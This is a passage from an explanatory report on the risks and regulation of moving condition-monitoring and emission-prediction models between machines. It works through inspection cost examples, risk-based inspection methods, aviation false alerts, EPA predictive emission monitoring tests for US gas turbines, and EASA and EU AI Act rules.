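The result is weaker than it sounds, because "no transfer" meant guessing at random among the four conditions. The next table compares guessing with a rule that always reports wing damage. It assumes that the four conditions are equally common, as the researchers' figures imply.

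| Method | Correct | False alarm | Missed damage | Wrong place | Utility for 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% | −2,375 |
| Always reporting wing damage | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | −750 |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |

Always reporting wing damage, without using any data, is worth 1,625 more than guessing. A transfer with an EVIT of 1,000 would count as positive but do worse than this rule. The simulated study has the same problem. It assumed that correct answers, false alarms and missed damage would be equally common without a transfer, which gives a utility of −3,667. Half its observations came from damaged structures, so always reporting damage would have scored at least −2,000.

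The link between similarity and quality is also less certain than it appears. Hughes and colleagues first gave equal weight to the aircraft's layout, scale, stiffness and density, and found almost no correlation between similarity and accuracy. They then chose the weights that maximised this correlation on the same 56 transfers, which reduced the weights for layout and stiffness to zero. The model that predicted quality was also biased towards curves in which accuracy rises with similarity. It would have been fairer to test the link on a ninth aircraft that had not been used to choose the weights.

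### A worked example

Without a transferred model, an operator would usually inspect machines on a schedule. Suppose that at each check a machine has a 5% chance of a fault, an inspection costs 10 and always finds the fault, and a missed fault costs 400. Repairs cost the same under every policy, so this comparison omits them. Inspecting every time costs 10 per check, and never inspecting costs 0.05 × 400 = 20 per check on average.

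If the operator inspects only after an alarm, and the model catches a share d of faults and raises false alarms on a share a of healthy machines, the cost per check is

10 × (0.05d + 0.95a) + 400 × 0.05(1 − d).

A model that catches 90% of faults with 10% false alarms costs 1.4 in inspections and 2.0 in missed faults, or 3.4 in total. One that catches 50% with 30% false alarms costs 3.1 in inspections and 10.0 in missed faults, or 13.1 in total, which is more than inspecting every time without a model.

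Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the model will transfer well and a 30% chance that it will transfer poorly. The average cost is 0.7 × 3.4 + 0.3 × 13.1 = 6.3, so using the transferred model saves about 3.7 per check compared with inspecting every time. The transfer remains worthwhile as long as the chance that it goes well is above 32%. If the 70% estimate is based on only ten earlier transfers, seven of them successful, the true chance could plausibly be as low as 35%.

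If the operator could reliably tell from a trial which case applied, they could return to inspecting every time in the bad case, and the average cost would fall from 6.3 to 5.4. During the trial, however, the operator still inspects every time and gives up the saving of 3.7. On these figures, a trial is worthwhile if it takes up no more than about a fifth of the period in which the operator would use the model, or two years out of ten.

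### What the average hides

A saving of 3.7 per check does not show how many faults the operator will miss. In 1,000 checks, 50 machines have a fault, and inspecting every time finds all of them. The model misses 5 if it transfers well and 25 if it transfers poorly. The expected number is 11, but neither case produces it. If the fleet is all one type of machine, the model may transfer poorly to most of it at once, so using the model on more machines would not average out the risk.

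The result also depends on the price of a missed fault, and the average saving disappears if that price is 735 instead of 400. If a fault could kill somebody, many operators would not accept a higher risk of missing it in return for cheaper inspections, whatever price an analyst assigned.

A safer approach is to first set a limit on missed faults, such as 10 per 1,000 checks, and then compare costs only among the policies that would stay within it even if the model transfers poorly.

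| Policy | Cost if the model transfers well | Cost if it transfers poorly | Average cost | Missed faults per 1,000 checks, well / poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Inspect only after an alarm | 3.4 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 5 / 25 |
| Inspect after an alarm, and at random in 60% of other checks | 7.4 | 11.2 | 8.5 | 2 / 10 |
| Never inspect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 / 50 |

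Inspecting only after an alarm has the lowest average cost but breaks the limit if the model transfers poorly. Adding random inspections meets the limit whether the model transfers well or poorly, and still saves 1.5 per check on average. The random inspections also help to show how well the model transferred, because about one in 172 machines without an alarm has a fault if it transferred well, compared with one in 28 if it transferred poorly.

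### Choosing which inspections to pay for

Most of the money spent on random inspections goes to healthy machines. An operator can do better by inspecting where the result is most likely to change a decision. The rule in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) is to inspect when the expected value of perfect information exceeds the cost of the inspection.

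Suppose replacing a part costs 100, a failure costs 400 and an inspection costs 10. If the model gives a 20% chance of failure, leaving the part alone costs 80 on average and replacing it costs 100. If an inspection showed for certain whether the part would fail, the operator would replace only failing parts, at an average cost of 20. That information is worth 60, more than the inspection costs. At a 2% chance of failure it is worth only 6, and at 95% only 5, because the better choice is already clear. With these costs, an inspection pays when the chance of failure is between about 3% and 90%. If the model's probabilities are overconfident, the operator would skip inspections that are needed.

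Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, used costs to schedule inspections of seven cutting tools. Worn tools leave a rougher surface, and the researchers counted a workpiece as spoiled if its roughness exceeded 0.9 micrometres. They set the cost of a spoiled workpiece at 1, replacing a tool at 0.25 and inspecting it at 0.05. They replaced a tool when the predicted chance of spoiling the workpiece reached 25%, which is the replacement cost divided by the cost of a spoiled workpiece.

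Researchers fitted a hierarchical model to the full histories of four tools and a few measurements of three others. Inspecting those three according to risk, rather than at regular intervals, reduced the number of inspections from ten to five, most of them late in each tool's life, and cut the total cost by 37%. One tool was replaced slightly earlier than under the regular schedule, and no workpiece was spoiled under either policy. The saving was measured on three tools and depends on costs that the researchers chose by hand. With fewer than four full histories, the model had too little data to predict accurately.

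Inspections can also improve the transferred model itself. In their work on laboratory bridges, Poole and colleagues inspected more often when the classifier was uncertain. They calculated

η = H / log C,

where C is the number of possible conditions and H is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. η is 0 when one condition has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely, and the researchers used it as the chance of an inspection. With five conditions, a classifier that gives one of them 96% and the others 1% each would trigger an inspection 14% of the time. Because this chance rarely falls to zero, the method sometimes checks answers that the classifier gives with confidence.

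Researchers moved classifiers in both directions between two bridges that they had tested at different temperatures. The transfer method required inspections for 10.2% of the observations in one direction and 12.0% in the other, compared with 23.4% and 31.5% for a classifier that learned only from the target bridge. The target-only classifier's final accuracy was no better. These percentages don't apply directly to continuous monitoring. At 144 readings a day, 10% would mean about 14 inspections a day, so an operator would have to use daily or weekly summaries instead.

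Results were less reliable on a third bridge, where the researchers had only 14 healthy observations to align the data with. In one of the two transfers to that bridge, at some stages the worst tenth of the repeats performed worse than the classifier that used no source data. When Poole and colleagues gave the initial alignment more weight, the worst alignments hardly changed even after inspections contradicted them. The method also sets no limit on the number of inspections, so an operator could use up the year's budget before the first fault develops.

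## Field experience and official requirements

When an alert leads an airline to remove a part, a workshop can open it and see whether it was damaged. Sorting these findings by aircraft would show how often a model fails on machines it was not fitted to, but companies publish few of them. More information is public about power stations, where US regulators let operators predict a turbine's pollution but require them to check the predictions against measurements.

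### False alerts in aircraft maintenance

Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, from October 2026, describes maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. This is difficult partly because an alert is hard to judge when it arrives. According to Aviation Week's *Airlines Using Predictive Maintenance Reap Big Benefits*, an airline that fully adopts predictive maintenance must be willing to remove parts that still work, or risk higher costs and more downtime later. A representative of Air France-KLM's maintenance division, which supplies the monitoring tool Prognos, told the magazine that "only afterward can you tell if the action was valid".

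If the workshop finds no damage after an alert, the cause of the false alert may still be unclear. A sensor may have failed, the threshold may have been too low, or the aircraft may differ from those the model was fitted to. Even a model that transfers perfectly will raise many false alerts when faults are rare.

To document a transfer failure, an operator has to know what the inspection found and which units supplied the training data, and has to show that the model works better on those units. False alarms on Chesterman's wind farm rose because the turbines began to supply reactive power. The same turbines had changed over time, so the case is not a failed transfer between units.

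The number of false alerts on each aircraft can help narrow down their cause. Suppose a fleet of 40 aircraft has 60 false alerts in a year. If they occurred independently and at the same rate on every aircraft, the chance that any aircraft had eight or more would be below 1%, so an aircraft with eight probably differs from the others. If its false alerts stop when technicians replace a sensor, the sensor was the likely cause. If they continue, and a model fitted to that aircraft's own data does not raise them, the more likely cause is the use of a model fitted to other aircraft. An even spread of false alerts is less useful for finding the cause, because a model fitted to another airline's fleet could be wrong in the same way on all 40 aircraft.

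Success stories have a similar weakness. The Air France-KLM representative said the company can show doubtful customers its experience with its own fleet, where it clearly sees the value. That experience is evidence about Air France-KLM's aircraft, but the models are still untested on the customer's.

### How US regulators test predicted emissions

Gas turbines and boilers produce nitrogen oxides, which operators usually measure with an analyser in the exhaust stack. A predictive emission monitoring system replaces the analyser with a model that estimates emissions from readings such as fuel flow and humidity. *Performance Specification 16* (2023), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets the conditions for using such a system to show compliance with many emission limits.

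Engineers must finish training the model before the test begins. They then run the unit at low, middle and high load and measure the emissions with a reference method. A system used to show continual compliance needs at least nine runs at each load. Each run lasts at least 21 minutes, so 27 runs take at least nine and a half hours or so. A system used only to report emissions above a threshold needs three runs at each load.

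The main measure is relative accuracy,

RA = (|d| + c) / M, where c = t × s / √n.

Here d is the average of the measured minus the predicted values, s is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of runs and M is the average measured value. The term c allows for chance variation when there are few runs, and t is 2.306 for nine runs. RA may not exceed 10% when predictions are above 100 parts per million (ppm), or 20% when they are between 10 and 100 ppm. The model must pass at every load.

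Suppose the measured emissions at middle load average 120 ppm, and the differences between predictions and measurements have a standard deviation of 6 ppm. Then c is 4.6 ppm, and the model passes if its average error is no more than 7.4 ppm. If it underestimates emissions by more than 4.6 ppm on average, it fails a separate bias test, and the operator must multiply later predictions by a correction factor. A model that underestimates by 6 ppm can therefore be used with a correction factor, but one that underestimates by 8 ppm is not accurate enough to use.

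Suppose the model underestimates by 3 ppm on the turbine it was fitted to, and the operator moves it to another turbine that emits 10 ppm more at the same readings. The underestimate becomes 13 ppm and RA rises to (13 + 4.6)/130 = 13.5%, so the model fails. The two remaining tests would not detect this difference, because one compares the spread of predicted and measured values, the other requires a correlation of at least 0.8, and a constant offset changes neither the spread nor the correlation.

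### Sensor checks and operating limits

The operator has to check every input sensor at least daily, for example by comparing it with other sensors. If a new sensor for an important input gives a different output or scale, the operator must repeat an accuracy test.

Before certification, the operator also sets an operating envelope, which is a minimum and maximum for each input. Predictions made outside it do not count as valid data. A model tested at 80% to 100% of a unit's range needs another test before the operator can use it at 50% to 100%. The operator must recertify the system after changes that could significantly alter emissions, and EPA lists turbine ageing among them. These rules address both kinds of shift, since the envelope limits the model's use in unfamiliar conditions and recertification covers changes in how the machine responds.

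*Performance Specification 16* sets accuracy requirements for the installed system, whatever unit supplied the training data. It has no clause on moving a model to another unit, so an operator could apparently install a model fitted elsewhere but would have to test it on the new unit. Under this rule, each of the 56 turbines without emission measurements in the fleet that Potts and colleagues studied would need a test before the operator could use its predictions to show compliance.

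Nine and a half hours of measurements cannot cover a year's weather. EPA therefore requires the operator to evaluate seasonal effects unless they are negligible, and to compare predictions with measurements again in later quarters.

### Six turbines of one type, six models

EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) kept the stricter rules for emissions trading separate. The table compares the compliance rules with the conditions EPA set for trading at one power station in 2012.

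| Requirement | Continual compliance | Emissions trading |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 27 runs at three loads | At least 720 operating hours alongside a certified direct monitor |
| Routine audit | Three runs, quarterly at first | Three runs, monthly |
| Inputs outside the envelope | Predictions are not valid data | The operator reports the maximum potential emission rate |
| Recertification after a significant change | 27 runs at three loads | Retraining, at least 90 runs at three loads, and 24 hours of startup and shutdown data |

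EPA's *Request for Approval of Alternative Monitoring Systems for Units G1 through G7* (2012) reports the results for the Harry L. Oswald power station in Arkansas. Six of the station's seven gas turbines were the same type. Their models used the same inputs and operating envelope, but each turbine had its own model and its own test. The correlation between predicted and measured emissions ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.017 pounds per million British thermal units (lb/mmBtu) on the best turbine and 0.038 on the worst. An operator who had tested only the best turbine would have underestimated the errors on the worst by more than half, even though each had its own model.

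At Oswald, EPA also required a check for unfamiliar combinations of inputs. If the training data contain no similar combination, the prediction is invalid even when every input is within its own limits. If invalid predictions last long enough to invalidate an hour, the operator must report 0.700 lb/mmBtu, about seven times the turbines' average emissions. Higher reported emissions use up more allowances in a trading programme, so the operator has a financial reason not to rely on extrapolation.

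Another requirement resembles an injection test. Engineers artificially fail each sensor in turn, let the system replace that sensor's reading with an estimate, and measure how much the predicted emissions change. If any single failure changes the prediction by more than 10%, the system has to raise an alarm whenever one sensor fails. Otherwise, the engineers test two sensors failing at once.

A daily test is less informative about transfer. The operator runs the model on a stored set of readings and checks that it gives almost the same answer as before. This can reveal a software error, but it can't detect a change in the turbine.

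### A request to approve a class of turbines

The trading rules address transfer between units. Under *Criteria for a class of affected units*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an owner can apply for approval of a monitoring system for a whole class of units. The owner must explain how the unit in the application represents the others.

According to EPA's *Updated Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2010), the power company NRG built a separate emission model for each of eight turbines from the same General Electric series at its T.H. Wharton station in Texas. It also pooled the training data from six turbines with new combustors into a "master" model, to show that the six formed a class, and applied for class approval for two units. In December 2008, EPA approved the eight individual models but denied the class application.

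An application can also fail on legal or procedural grounds, so the denial does not prove that the master model was inaccurate. The individual results show why an owner might have expected a shared model to work and why a regulator might hesitate. Over the full test, all eight models passed, four with correlations of 0.999 and four with correlations from 0.936 to 0.964. During startup and shutdown, the lowest correlation was 0.866.

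The two remaining turbines received new combustors after their models were approved. EPA ruled that this changed emissions significantly from the training conditions, so NRG could not use the new operating envelopes until it recertified both models. In the meantime, it reported those turbines' emissions by another method. For the purposes of the model, EPA treated the change much like a move to a new unit, even though the turbines were the same machines.

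Zheng, Palmer and Swanson certified a prediction system on a turbine installed in 2015 and later raised the possibility of a class model for similar turbines. The certification supports the model for that turbine, so a class model would need results from other turbines.

### The record in service

After EPA proposed its specification in 2005, some commenters objected that the 10% limit for predictive systems was half the 20% allowed for direct monitors used for the same purposes. EPA kept the 10% limit in its 2009 final rule. It replied that the 20% limit dated from the 1970s and that data from installed predictive systems showed an overwhelming majority could repeatedly meet the 10% limit.

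More recent evidence comes from EPA's *Request for Changes to the PEMS Approval for Units THW31 through THW34* (2025), which also covers Wharton's other four turbines. EPA reduced the required audits there from monthly to quarterly because of the "very high observed passing rate" at all units with approved predictive systems. This evidence is valuable because it comes from repeated measurements on working machines, and EPA trusted it enough to relax a rule. But the letter gives no pass rate, and each approved system had already passed a long test on its own unit. Their record shows that locally tested models can stay accurate, but not whether an untested model will work on a new turbine.

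A model can also pass an audit without capturing differences between units. At Oswald, the audit accepted an average error of up to 0.020 lb/mmBtu for low-emitting turbines. Average measured emissions on the six similar turbines ranged from 0.098 to 0.106 lb/mmBtu. The letter labels these figures as variances, but they reproduce its mean differences, so they must be averages. A model moved between two of these turbines could be wrong by the full 0.008 difference between the highest and lowest averages and still pass.

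Less frequent audits also let errors persist longer. An operator who audits on the first day of one quarter and the last day of the next leaves almost six months between checks, compared with about two months under the monthly rule. A grace period of 168 operating hours can extend the gap. In return for the relaxed schedule, EPA required NRG to report the readings from each audit run as well as the pass or fail result. Those readings could show a growing error before it is large enough to fail an audit.

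A similar audit of a fault detector would mostly measure its false alarms, because few machines would have a fault on the day of the test.

### Aviation and EU rules in preparation

EASA already asks for service experience and evidence of detection in its rules for helicopter monitoring. For machine learning more broadly, it has published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 is AI that assists people, and Level 2 is AI that works with them as a team. The guidance is the basis for a rulemaking task in which EASA is developing a general framework and then adapting the rules for particular areas of aviation.

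Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a three-month consultation on the general framework. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, which most monitoring models use.

Under EASA's approach, a developer defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence that a model has learned what it should. For a transferred model, it matters which differences between machines the developer includes in the domain. If a compressor model's domain covers only altitude, speed and throttle,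 compressors in different positions on the aircraft could fall within it even though they start with different surge margins.

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these include many stand-alone systems used in critical infrastructure, so a power company would have to work out whether each of its monitoring models is one of them. The duties for this group were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, there will be no enforcement record to show what evidence regulators accept for a model moved from one machine to another.
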